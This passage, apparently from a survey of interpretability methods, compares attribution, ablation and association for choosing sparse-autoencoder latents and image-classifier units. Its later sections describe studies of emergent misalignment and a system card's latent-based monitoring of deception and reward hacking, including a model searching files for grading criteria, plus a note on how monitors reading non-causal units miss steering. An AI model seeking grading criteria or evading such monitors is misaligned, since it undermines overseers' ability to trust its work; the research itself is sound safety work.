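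The error term explains this result. When one latent replaces another, the reconstruction can change a lot even though the model's activation barely changes. The autoencoder's error then changes in the opposite direction and cancels most of the difference. Li's test kept the old error, so this cancellation didn't happen. Many changes in which latents are selected therefore change how the dictionary describes an activation but have little effect on the model. The output test covered only one task and one pair of autoencoders, but the equation for x implies that the error must be updated along with the latents.

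### Latents that act through attention

People often label a latent by the output words it promotes, which they find by multiplying its direction by the matrix that produces the logits. This method misses any latent that works by changing which positions later attention heads read from.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, looked for such latents using only the weights of Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models. For a head in the next layer, let W_Q and W_K be the matrices that produce its queries and keys, and let d be the length of a query. If latent i is active at one position and latent j at an earlier one, they add roughly

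s_ij = (vᵢW_Q) · (vⱼW_K) / √d

to the strength of the match between the two positions, after the usual normalisation of vᵢ and vⱼ. Liu and Deng looked for latents whose queries would concentrate almost all of a head's attention on a few others, and for latents whose keys would attract a lot of attention.

They then removed these latents on the prompts that activated them most. For comparison, they removed other latents that were active at the same position and had directions of similar length. Removing a latent chosen for its queries changed the attention pattern by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing its comparison, depending on the model and layer. For latents chosen for their keys, the median was 9 to 37 times. These tests show that the latents affect attention in the next layer, but they don't measure how much this affects the final output.

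Averaged across layers, only about a quarter of the latents in the Gemma models promoted a clear group of related words, though that share depends on Liu and Deng's cut-offs. The remaining latents tended to play a larger role in attention, although the two groups overlapped a lot in this respect. A researcher who keeps only latents with recognisable output words would therefore tend to discard those that direct attention.

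An ordinary gradient includes these latents' effect on attention weights, but attribution graphs omit it because they hold those weights fixed.

### How scores depend on the dictionary

Splitting one latent into several can push an important concept out of a ranking. Suppose a larger dictionary replaces latent 1 in the small network with two latents that have the same direction and an activation of 0.5 each. Each replacement has an integrated-gradients score of 0.35, compared with 0.7 for the original. With a threshold of 0.5, the circuit would include the original latent but neither replacement, even though the network hasn't changed.

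A concept can also be split among latents that respond to it in different contexts. If one latent responds to "digital" and another to "Digital", each keeps its full score on the prompts where it is active, but its average over all prompts falls. In the acronym example, three features were active on the same word but differed in the letter cases and contexts they responded to. Only the word's first letter mattered there, so Ameisen and colleagues treated the three as one unit. None of the automatic grouping methods they tried produced all the groups they needed.

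A small dictionary has the opposite problem. One broad latent might cover two narrower concepts, one of which raises the output by 0.5 while the other lowers it by 0.5. Its score would be 0, and a researcher would overlook both concepts.

Dictionaries of the same size differ too, because training starts from random weights. Li trained several autoencoders on the same layers of Pythia-70M and tried to rebuild the graph of one from the latents of another. Matching latents one to one recovered 22% of the graph's squared size. Writing each direction as a combination of several directions from the other dictionary recovered 57%, and only a fifth of the directions could be written using just one. Two dictionaries can therefore contain much of the same information without having the same units, so a ranking of individual latents may change when the autoencoder is retrained.

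Part of the disagreement comes from the selection rule. For the latents active in one autoencoder, the combinations recovered 85% of the graph when they could use any latent in the other autoencoder, but 47% when they could use only its active latents. Adding back the 10% of inactive latents closest to the cutoff reversed 73% of that drop.

Moving from neurons to latents doesn't automatically make attributions more stable either. In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) applied the same six attribution methods to both in a classifier for Alzheimer's disease. They measured how much the attributions change when the input changes slightly, so a lower score is better. For gradient times activation, the score for patients with the disease was 5.61 with neurons and 5.63 with latents. It improved substantially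 only when they combined the latents with a second network trained to produce stable attributions.

The dictionary also determines how much of the output is attributed to the error. Without latent 1, the error in the small network would be (1, 1, 0.4), and its integrated-gradients score would rise from 0.2 to 0.9. In an earlier version of their work on feature circuits, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) observed that errors accounted for less of the total effect in circuits built on better autoencoders, and suggested using this share to judge an autoencoder. On a single task, a low share is only weak evidence that the autoencoder is good, because an error can contain one missing concept that raises the output and another that lowers it by the same amount.

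## Do features that track a behaviour also drive it?

Researchers often choose latents for a task by association, running the model on many prompts and looking for latents whose activations rise with the behaviour they are studying. They can instead choose latents by effect, either by changing a latent and measuring how far the output moves, or by using a gradient to estimate how far it would move.

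A unit can track the output perfectly without affecting it. Suppose two hidden units, a and b, both equal the input x, and the output is b. The correlation between a and the output is 1, but no later step uses a, so changing it never changes the output. Someone who has only recorded activations and outputs can't tell which unit affects the output, because a and b have the same value on every input.

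An association can also have the opposite sign from the causal effect. In the small network, F rises from 0 to 0.5 as h3 goes from 0 to 2, so a straight line through these two points has a slope of 0.25. But raising h3 alone by 1 lowers F by 0.25. The signs differ because h1 and h2 rise at the same time as h3, and the slope includes their effects on F.

### A dispute about image classifiers

In image classifiers, some units respond mostly to one class of picture. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether these units matter more than others. They borrowed a measure of class selectivity from neuroscience,

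selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on ships and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that responds only to ships has a selectivity of 1.

They set one unit at a time to zero in three networks and measured how much the loss on test images rose. (They used zero because fixing units at their means raised the loss more in a trial on one type of network.) In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and this rise in loss was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network for the ten image classes of CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so more selective filters tended to matter less. Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.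 In a 50-layer ImageNet network, selective filters were also no more important than others.

Morcos and colleagues concluded that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance and that highly selective units might even harm a network. They warned that explaining networks through such units may mislead people. Part of their case was that batch normalisation, a widely used training technique that rescales activations, lowers the selectivity of filters. They acknowledged that they had tested selectivity for whole classes, and that selectivity for features might differ.

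Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, ran similar ablations but measured accuracy on each class separately. One unit in a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Each class makes up only 1/365 of the average, so a loss of 23 points on one class lowers overall accuracy by just 0.06 points.

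For more than half of the units in that network's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points. Some of these drops could be due to chance, since each class had only 200 test images and the largest of 365 changes will usually be large. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions in the layer's activation space, each of which mixes many units. This lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class less than removing single units did, so chance can't explain the whole result.

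As in the other study, Zhou and colleagues found that removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less. The relationship reversed when they scored only the worst-affected class. Both results can hold because a unit used for two of 365 classes can be crucial for those two and barely affect the average.

Even for single classes, selectivity doesn't reliably predict the size of the damage. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude between selectivity and the largest drop in accuracy on any class. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. Selectivity is more useful for predicting which class will suffer. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the selectivity of units in three networks, and it correctly identified the worst-affected class for 38% of units in two other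 networks, compared with 0.3% for picking one of the 365 classes at random.

Both studies mostly removed units one at a time, which can miss the effect of units that back each other up, as h1 and h2 do. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) makes this objection and cites experiments by Amjad and colleagues, who removed many units together and got results suggesting that selectivity is beneficial. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a test without single-unit ablation, in which Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. In a follow-up, they found that reducing selectivity made networks more robust to naturalistic corruptions of their input. This evidence bears on whether networks work better without selective units, but it doesn't show that the selective units in an ordinary network contribute nothing to its predictions.

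### Filters that match visible things

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied selectivity for features, a question Morcos and colleagues had left open. They used a VGG-16 network that classifies 365 kinds of scene. For each of the 512 filters in its last convolutional layer, they marked the image positions where the filter's activation was in its highest 1% of values. A separate network marked the positions of 1,825 concepts, such as trees, wheels and colours. They measured the match between a filter and a concept as the area covered by both divided by the area covered by at least one.

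Each filter took the name of its best-matching concept. Matches of 4% or more covered 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One filter, unit 150, matched aeroplanes at 9%, although the training labels named only scenes, such as airfields and hangars. A 9% match is stronger than it sounds, because the filter always marks 1% of positions. If aeroplanes covered 0.2% of positions, even a filter that marked every aeroplane completely would score only 20%.

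Such a match is still an association. To measure effects, Bau and colleagues removed each filter and tested how well the network could tell one kind of scene from all the others. Guessing would score 50% on this test. The four filters whose removal most reduced accuracy on ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Filters removed | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
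|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing the four filters most important for ski resorts lowered the accuracy on that scene to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important filters for each scene lowered the accuracy on that scene to 53.0% on average. Bau and colleagues ranked the filters on training images and tested the removals on separate images, so the ranking wasn't fitted to the test images.

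These results show that the network relies mostly on a few filters to recognise a scene. They are weaker evidence that a filter's label predicts its effect, because Bau and colleagues chose the filters by effect and looked at the labels afterwards, though they did find that filters important to many scenes tended to match concepts better than filters important to one scene or none. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) is sceptical of the earlier results by Zhou and colleagues. It puts the average loss of accuracy on a class at about 8% and guesses that removing all 37 aeroplane filters from a ResNet would barely affect its recognition of aeroplanes.

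Bau and colleagues came closer to testing labels directly in networks that generate images. In a network that draws churches, removing 20 tree filters removed more than half of the tree pixels and left other objects intact. Activating 20 door filters added doors to buildings but not to the sky. A match between a filter and an object is more likely to reflect a cause in a generator than in a classifier, because the generator's filter is active before the object is drawn and helps to draw it.

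### What natural prompts leave open

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that measures of association cannot, in general, determine the effect of changing a latent if the researcher has only the activations and outputs from natural prompts.

Let H be the model's activation on a prompt, covering every word position after the first, and let F(H) be the output score, here the log-probability of the right answer. An intervention adds an edit Δ(H) to the activation. The quantity they want to know is

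α = E[ Δ(H) · ∇F(H) ],

where ∇F(H) is the gradient and E averages over prompts. This is the first-order estimate behind attribution patching, with the sign set so that a positive α means the edit raises the output.

Suppose the recorded activations of units a and b are (0, 0) and (1, 1), with outputs 0 and 1. The output could equal b, or it could equal b + t(a − b) for any number t, because a − b is 0 on every recorded input. With the second formula, raising a alone by 1 changes the output by t. Since t could be 5, 0 or −5 without changing the records, we can't tell from them how a affects the output.

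In general, let V contain all the directions that can be built from differences between the observed activations. In the example, V contains only the direction (1, 1). Choose any list of numbers ζ perpendicular to V, and any observed activation x₁. The function

F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

gives the same output as F on every observed prompt. Every correlation or statistical test computed from those prompts therefore gives the same result for both functions. But the effect of an edit whose average is ū differs between them by ū · ζ. Unless ū lies entirely within V, some choice of ζ gives the effect any size and either sign.

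The proof assumes that F_ζ is a possible response function whenever F is. Formally, adding a constant and any weighted sum of the activations to a function in the set under consideration must give another function in that set. A researcher who knew that the output doesn't depend on a could set t to 0, and one who knew a limit on how steeply the output can change could narrow the effect to a range. A researcher who has the model's weights knows the function and can get its slopes from a backward pass. The proof only rules out determining effects from recorded activations and outputs alone.

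In the experiments, the edits lay almost entirely outside V. Guo and colleagues compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length. No such group, or stratum, in their test data had more than 11 prompts, so the activations within a stratum could vary along at most ten dimensions. For steering, which adds a multiple of a latent's direction to the activation, over 99.9% of the typical edit's length lay outside V.

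This was almost inevitable with such small strata. More prompts would widen the span, but an activation in Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 numbers at each word, so covering every direction at ten words would take more than 35,000 prompts in one stratum.

### Three reasons a probe can be wrong

Guo and colleagues use a linear probe to turn an association into a predicted effect. For each latent, they measure how far the activation at the final word points along the latent's direction, and fit a straight line that predicts the output score from this measurement. They multiply the line's slope by the average change an edit makes to the measurement, which gives the predicted change in the score.

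They prove that the probe-implied change minus the first-order effect α equals a Stein residual, plus an omitted-variable term, minus an edit–gradient covariance.

- The Stein residual arises when the output curves. The probe's slope compares different prompts, while the gradient measures the slope at each one. If a unit takes the values −1 and 1 and the output is its cube, the fitted line has a slope of 1, but the gradient is 3 at both points.
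- The omitted-variable term arises because other quantities change together with the latent on natural prompts, whereas an edit changes only the latent. It accounts for the whole error in the case of a, and for the wrong sign of h3. It also covers edits at word positions that the probe doesn't read.
- The edit–gradient covariance arises when the edit is larger on prompts where the output is more sensitive. It is zero for steering by a fixed amount, but ablation makes a bigger change on prompts where the latent is more active.

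Guo and colleagues illustrate the covariance with a unit that is 0 or 2 equally often and an output equal to a quarter of the unit's square. Setting the unit to 0 changes it by 0 when it was already 0 and by −2 when it was 2. The gradients at those two values are 0 and 1, so the average product of edit and gradient is −1. The probe has a slope of 0.5 and the average edit is −1, so the probe implies an average output change of −0.5.

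In this example the probe happens to be right. Setting the unit to 0 leaves one output at 0 and lowers the other from 1 to 0, an average change of −0.5. The three terms account for the difference between a probe and a first-order estimate, but that estimate can also be wrong when an edit is large.

### Tests on four language models

Guo and colleagues compared the two kinds of prediction in four models, using one sparse autoencoder at one layer of each. The prompts came from eleven tasks, including capitals, languages, antonyms and sums. They used 7,063 prompts to choose latents and 1,755 others to test them. Their main selection method, FDFI, scores how much a latent's activation helps predict the output, accounting for the tendency of latents to be active together.

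They then set one latent at a time to zero at every position except the first. The table compares the predictions with the measured changes in output.

| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient has the right sign | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Probe has the right sign | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Gradient's correlation with the effect | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
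| Probe's correlation with the effect | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.42 |

The probe's accuracy figures for sign are below the 50% expected from a coin toss. They cover only ablations that changed the output, so a prediction of no change counts as wrong. The probe reads only the final word, so it predicts no change whenever the latent is inactive there. The low figures therefore don't mean that the probe usually predicts the wrong sign.

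In a later analysis, Guo and colleagues fitted probes to averages over all the words of the prompt. These probes almost always responded to an edit, so the original comparison makes association look worse than it needs to. But the sign of their prediction was still opposite to that of the first-order effect for 34% to 54% of latents in GPT-2 and the Gemma models, and for about 16% in Llama.

The probes also greatly overestimated the size of effects. For the latents that FDFI selected, the first-order effect of steering was typically 3% to 5% of what the probe implied. Random error in the probes can produce a gap like this, but the gap was smaller in simulations, with typical ratios of 7% to 23%. When steering was very small, the gradient matched the measured effect almost exactly, but this is mainly a check on the calculation, since a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small change.

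Larger steps are a harder test of the gradient. When Guo and colleagues steered by as much as a latent's highest observed activation, the gradient still had the right sign for about 95% or more of the FDFI latents. At five times that amount, the measured response per unit of steering differed from the gradient by more than 50% for most latents.

For example, given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Setting FDFI's top-ranked latent to zero raised the probability only to 0.353. Zeroing the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, even though that latent's activation changed by only a quarter as much. The gradient approximately predicted both changes.

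Guo and colleagues chose this example after the main analysis, using a rule that required the gradient-based selection to have the larger effect. Only this combination of model and task qualified, so the example illustrates the difference but isn't evidence of how common it is. The same latent had a much smaller effect on two similar prompts, raising "Arabic" from 0.448 to 0.462 and "Italian" from 0.622 to 0.629.

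In a broader comparison, Guo and colleagues used each method to choose up to ten latents for each of 28 combinations of model and task, then set those latents to zero on new prompts. The sets chosen by gradient had a larger average effect than those chosen by correlation or by probe slope in all 28 cases, partly because the gradient method chose sets to maximise an estimate of this effect. The gradient sets did better than the FDFI sets in 23 cases but worse on average in Gemma-2-2B, and the overall difference could be due to the choice of tasks. A careful measure of association can therefore find latents with large effects, even though it doesn't predict how large those effects will be.

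The evidence comes from only one layer per model and from small strata, and FDFI selected only 24 latent-task pairs for Llama. A latent with a larger effect on the answer's probability isn't necessarily the better one to intervene on. Someone who wants to stop a model from giving a particular answer may prefer a latent with a smaller effect and fewer side effects.

### Latents that read and latents that write

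A latent's input weights determine when it switches on, and its direction determines what it adds to the activation. These two sets of weights need not relate to the same thing, so a latent might reliably detect French text but do little to make the model write French.

Guo and colleagues cite Arad, Mueller and Belinkov's 2025 paper on steering with sparse autoencoders among studies in which evidence from a latent's activations and from its effects on the output rarely coincide. Researchers can find good detectors by searching for inputs that activate a latent, but to find latents suitable for steering, they have to look at the effects on the output.

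Liu and Deng used the weights to look for both roles. They compared each latent's input weights with the model's word embeddings to find which words activate it, and compared its output direction with the matrix that produces the logits to find which words it promotes. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first comparison gave a clear group of related words for many latents in the earliest layers, but for almost none after the first third of the model. The second gave a clear group for almost no latents in the earliest layers, but for over half in the final layer.

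The Gemma models didn't show this division. In both comparisons, many such latents appeared near the start and end of the network, and fewer in the middle. The two comparisons give similar results because Gemma uses the same matrix for input and output words, and the two sets of weights in its latents are closely aligned.

Liu and Deng also tested effects on the output. They removed latents that promoted a clear group of words and measured the change in the logit of the most strongly promoted word. As in their attention tests, they paired each latent with a matched one for comparison. Removing these latents changed the logit more than removing their matches in 88% to 100% of pairs. Median changes ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for these latents and from 0.02 to 0.13 for the matched ones. Each test used the prompt that activated the latent most, so typical effects are probably smaller.

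An early latent that only detects a word can still have a large effect on the output through the later layers that use it. The input-side and output-side labels describe what a latent responds to and what it promotes directly, so a researcher still has to measure its total effect.

### What association is good for

To detect an object using a unit, the unit's activation only needs to be associated with that object. Bau and colleagues used unit 150 to detect aeroplanes in ImageNet, although the network had not been trained on ImageNet's photographs or classes. A threshold on the unit's activation distinguished aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The unit can serve as a detector whether or not the network uses it to recognise airfields.

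Monitoring means detecting a behaviour while the model is in use, so the association also has to hold when people change how they use the model. In the two-unit example, a monitor that reads unit a predicts the output perfectly on every natural input. If someone steers the model by changing unit b, the output changes but unit a doesn't, so the monitor misses the change. A monitor that reads unit b would detect it, because unit b produces the output.

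Association can also suggest which latents to test. Guo and colleagues recommend using association statistics to find candidates, but say that claims about an intervention's effects need evidence about the intervention itself. Researchers who compare a misaligned model with its original version can similarly choose between the latents whose activations differ most and those whose attributions differ most.

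Researchers can also use the two kinds of evidence in the opposite order. When Marks and colleagues repaired their classifier of professions, they first found latents by estimated effect, then chose which to remove based on association, by looking at what those latents responded to.

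## How is a shortlist of features made at an affordable cost?

Changing each latent in turn and measuring the output would show which ones have an effect, but there are usually far too many to test this way. Researchers therefore score all the latents with a fast method, shortlist some and intervene only on those.

### Counting passes

Suppose a model has 12 layers with 10,000 units each, and a researcher wants to measure the importance of all 120,000 units, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts. The table counts forward and backward passes equally. It is based on 20 steps for integrated gradients, ten random orders of the units per pair for the Shapley value, and a speed of ten passes a second.

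| Method | Passes per pair | Passes for 100 pairs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 3 | 300 | 30 seconds |
| Integrated gradients, input path | 41 | 4,100 | 7 minutes |
| Integrated gradients, layer by layer | 482 | 48,200 | 80 minutes |
| Patching every unit | 120,002 | 12 million | 14 days |
| Shapley values from random orders | 1.2 million | 120 million | 139 days |
| Integrated gradients, unit by unit | 4.8 million | 480 million | 1.5 years |

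The three versions of integrated gradients differ in what moves along the path. In the first, the input moves from the reference prompt to the original one, and all the activations change with it. Each backward pass gives the slopes for every unit, so the same 41 passes are enough for all 12 layers. In the second, which Marks and colleagues used for their feature circuits, the activations of one layer move together in a straight line, and each layer needs its own 20 steps.

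The third version moves one unit while the others in its layer keep their original activations. By completeness, the result approaches the exact effect of patching that unit, so this version uses 40 passes to approximate what a single patched pass can measure. It also measures something different from the first version, since moving the small network's units one at a time attributes no effect to h1 and h2.

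Estimating the Shapley value from ten orderings for each of 100 pairs gives only 1,000 samples per unit, while Ghorbani and Zou's plain sampling needed about 100,000 per filter. Even with their bandit method, the Shapley value would be the wrong tool for a first screen.

Patching every unit separately takes too long in a large model. Kramár and colleagues counted 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla. At ten passes a second, patching them all would take more than eight years per pair of prompts. Patching each neuron at all 1,024 positions together would cut this to about 2.6 million passes, or three days per pair, but the results wouldn't show at which position a neuron mattered.

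A large dictionary doesn't always require many tests. If the replacement value is zero, only active latents need testing, because the others are already zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, so a 15-token prompt needs at most about 4,500 ablations. At ten passes a second, that takes under eight minutes.

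### Choosing what to contrast

Templeton and colleagues often used attribution to choose which latents to ablate. In their case studies they ablated every active latent, which let them check this method. The correlation between attributions and ablation effects was 0.8.

In one case, Claude 3 Sonnet had to complete "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The output score was the logit of "Sacramento" minus the logit of "Albany". Eight of the ten latents with the highest attributions were also among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with three of the ten most active latents. The five latents with the largest effects included one for the Los Angeles Lakers, which was the 70th most active, and one for California, which was the 97th. A shortlist of the most active latents would have needed 97 entries to include both.

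The researchers then asked about the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The latents for Bryant and the Lakers still had the largest effects on the answer, "Boston", but those for California and Los Angeles had little effect. So attribution had picked out latents that mattered for the first question, not just any latents related to the subject.

Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked. With a baseline word other than "Albany", the top latents could be ones broadly related to trivia questions or places. For example, if a latent raises the logits of "Sacramento" and "Albany" by 2 each, its effect on the difference is 0. If the baseline word is "the", whose logit the latent doesn't affect, its effect is 2. Scores against "Albany" therefore measure why the model chose one capital over the other, while scores against "the" also include why it named a city at all.

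Comparing pairs or sets of prompts can remove what they share in the same way. Templeton and colleagues looked for latents active on every prompt about a concept, then discarded those also active on contrasting prompts. This was especially useful for images, because some latents were active on almost any picture. After they discarded latents active on a picture of Taylor Swift, the top latent for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge was the one for the bridge. But a contrast can also remove something the behaviour needs, if it matters equally on both sides.

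### Averages, signs and rare latents

After scoring each latent on each prompt, a researcher has to combine the scores. Suppose four latents have the following attributions on ten prompts.

| Latent | Scores | Average | Average absolute value | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 on all ten | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | 2 on five, −1.8 on five | 0.1 | 1.9 | 2 |
| C | 2.5 on one, 0 on nine | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
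| D | 0.4 on five, −0.4 on five | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the shortlist has room for two, the signed average selects A and C, the average absolute value selects B and D, and the largest absolute value selects C and B.

B's signed average is small because its effects, though large, mostly cancel. Kramár and colleagues average absolute values to reduce the risk of missing such units. However, they define a unit's true contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, which allows cancellation. A unit like B can therefore rank near the top of their screen but turn out to contribute little when they patch it. Some extra patching is better than missing an important unit.

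Taking absolute values also makes noise look like a real effect. If D has no real effect and its scores are estimation errors, the errors cancel in the signed average but not in the average absolute value. The signed average is better for finding latents that push a behaviour in one direction, for example to suppress it, while the average absolute value is better for finding all the latents involved.

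Averaging a latent's scores over tokens can also distort the shortlist, because the average depends on prompt length. A latent that scores 2 on one token and 0 on the rest averages 0.2 in a ten-token prompt and 0.02 in a 100-token prompt, though its estimated effect on the output is 2 in both. The sum over tokens estimates the effect of changing the latent everywhere in the prompt, so it is better for comparing how much a latent matters to prompts of different lengths.

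Latent C decides the output on one prompt and does nothing on the others. With 99 irrelevant prompts instead of nine, its average score would fall from 0.25 to 0.025. A researcher can keep such latents by averaging only over the prompts where they are active, or by ranking latents by their largest score. Both rules also select some latents by mistake, because among millions of latents some will have one large but inaccurate score. Scoring each kind of prompt separately is safer if there are several examples of each kind.

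For rare latents, it is also important to multiply each activation by its slope before averaging. Suppose C has an activation of 1 and a slope of 2.5 on one of ten prompts, and both are 0 on the rest. The average product is 0.25. Averaging the activations and slopes first would give 0.1 · 0.25 = 0.025. The difference comes from the edit–gradient covariance. Guo and colleagues found that this covariance was larger than the product of the averages for a substantial share of the latents they ablated.

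### How long should the list be?

A researcher can keep a fixed number of units, such as the 100 with the largest effects, or every unit whose effect is above a threshold. A fixed number makes the amount of later work predictable, but it returns 100 units even if none of them matters. A threshold can return no units or 50,000. It also has to be adjusted for which output score is used, because the log-probability of a whole answer can change much more than the logit of one word.

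The follow-up test often limits how long the shortlist can be. Suppose a researcher steers with each latent and generates one answer to each of 44 prompts. Testing 2.1 million latents would take about 92 million answers, compared with 44,000 for 1,000 latents and 4,400 for 100. Each answer takes many forward passes, and a careful test repeats the process at several steering strengths.

The list shouldn't be too short either. Guo and colleagues took the latents that their association method, FDFI, had selected for 28 combinations of model and task, and steered with each one, using its highest observed activation as the steering strength. Attribution ranked the latent with the largest response first in 16 of the 28 cases, compared with three for FDFI's own score and one for the probe slope. Testing only attribution's first choice would still have missed the most effective latent in the other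 12 cases.

### OpenAI's search for the causes of misaligned answers

Researchers at OpenAI have selected latents both by activation and by attribution while studying emergent misalignment. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on bad advice about one topic, such as health or car repair, may start giving malicious answers on unrelated topics.

In the earlier study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o before and after such fine-tuning. They ran both versions on 44 prompts and ranked 2.1 million latents by how much their average activation had increased. They then steered with each of the top 1,000, using the strongest setting that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. A latent for a "toxic persona", ranked 10th, controlled the misalignment most strongly. Ten latents they singled out for inducing or suppressing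 misalignment ranked between 10th and 573rd, so a list of the top 100 would have missed six.

A list of increases also leaves out latents whose activation fell. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported the same test on the 1,000 latents with the largest decreases. Steering with the latent whose activation fell most brought misaligned answers below 1% in every misaligned model tested, with incoherent answers also below 1%. Many of the latents that best restored good behaviour did little to misalign the original model when the researchers suppressed them. Unit h1 in the small network has the same asymmetry between denoising and noising.

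Ranking latents by how much their activations change requires two closely related models to compare, and the latents that change most do not necessarily cause the behaviour. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) therefore switched to attribution within a single model.

They start from a prompt and an answer that shows the behaviour. Let L be the model's log-loss on that answer, which is low when the model gives the answer a high probability. Let a_t be the activation of a middle layer at token t of the prompt, ā the average activation over a large set of prompts, and d_i the direction of latent i. The projection a_t · d_i measures how far the activation points along that direction. Replacing it with its average is a form of mean ablation, and it changes the loss by

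ΔL = L(a_t · d_i ← ā · d_i) − L(a_t · d_i).

A positive ΔL means that the answer becomes less likely without the latent's direction. Measuring this exactly takes a forward pass for each direction, which is too much for a dictionary of about 2 million latents. With g_t as the gradient of L with respect to a_t, the first-order estimate is

δ_i,t = −(g_t · d_i)((a_t − ā) · d_i).

Dupre la Tour and Mossing average δ over the tokens of the prompt. They do the same for a second answer to the same prompt, one without the behaviour, and subtract. They then average the differences over many pairs of answers and call the result Δ-attribution.

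Suppose a latent's projection is 3 and its average is 1. If the slope of the loss is −0.2 for the misaligned answer and 0.1 for the good one, the two attributions are 0.4 and −0.2, and the difference is 0.6. A latent that makes any fluent answer more likely might have the same slope of −0.5 for both. Its attribution would then be 1 for each answer, and the difference would be 0.

A language model processes the prompt before it produces either answer, so the activations on the prompt are the same for both. Comparing these activations would give 0 for every latent, so the whole difference comes from the gradients.

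As a simplification, the formula uses projections instead of the latents' own activations, so an inactive latent can make the list if its direction overlaps with that of an active one. Suppose the activation is (1, 0), the average is (0, 0) and the gradient of the loss is (−1, 0). A latent with direction (1, 0) scores 1. Another with direction (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8 · 0.8 = 0.64, even if its activation in the autoencoder is zero. Several latents with similar directions can therefore make the list even though they represent one finding.

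### What the two lists contained

Dupre la Tour and Mossing first studied a model that had become broadly misaligned after being fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. They sampled 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers and kept the 100 latents with the largest Δ-attribution. Many of these latents had directions close to the output codes of words such as "outrage", "fraudulent" and "immoral". They tested each latent by steering the misaligned model away from it and a separate, aligned model towards it, and had GPT-5 grade the answers.

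For comparison, the top 100 latents by difference in activation between the misaligned and the aligned model were tested in the same way. The Δ-attribution list contained more latents that could steer the models towards or away from misalignment, and the average effect of its latents was larger.

The second case was a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The comparison used 148 pairs of answers, and the attribution list again did better than the activation list.

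The same latent ranked first by Δ-attribution in both cases. Steering with it also had the strongest effect in both, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Passages of heated political argument activated it most, and steering with it produced aggressive, incendiary answers, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. They had not expected such different behaviours to share a top latent.

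The comparison favours attribution, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the score. The attribution list came from pairs of answers by one model and the activation list came from two models, so some of the advantage could be due to the better-matched contrast. Guo and colleagues' ablation tests are a cleaner comparison because both kinds of selection used the same prompts. In most combinations of model and task, latents chosen by attribution had larger average effects than those chosen by differences in average activation.

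Steering tests what a latent can do when set to a new value, while attribution estimates what it did on a particular prompt. A latent that was inactive, and so played no part in the original answer, may still have a steep slope and be excellent for steering. Dupre la Tour and Mossing similarly distinguish gradients, which find latents that could produce an answer, from attributions, which also require the latent to be active. For this reason, they recommend computing attributions on answers the model produced, not on answers written for it.

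The provocative latent did well on both measures, so it is a good candidate for a real cause. A latent that only steers well might be the right choice for controlling the model, but it wouldn't explain the original behaviour.

### How developers chose features in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview describes several ways of choosing features. The method usually depended on the purpose of the analysis.

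To monitor training, a program built contrasting pairs of prompts for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), and found latents that corresponded to those concepts. The researchers recorded each latent's highest activation on each sampled transcript and flagged transcripts in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. Because they used the maximum, one brief, strong activation could flag a long transcript. They then removed groups of transcripts where the latent was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading a text about deception, and reviewed the most concerning of the remaining transcripts by hand. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" latent was active while the model searched the file system for grading criteria. Choosing latents by association is reasonable here because they only have to detect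 the behaviour.

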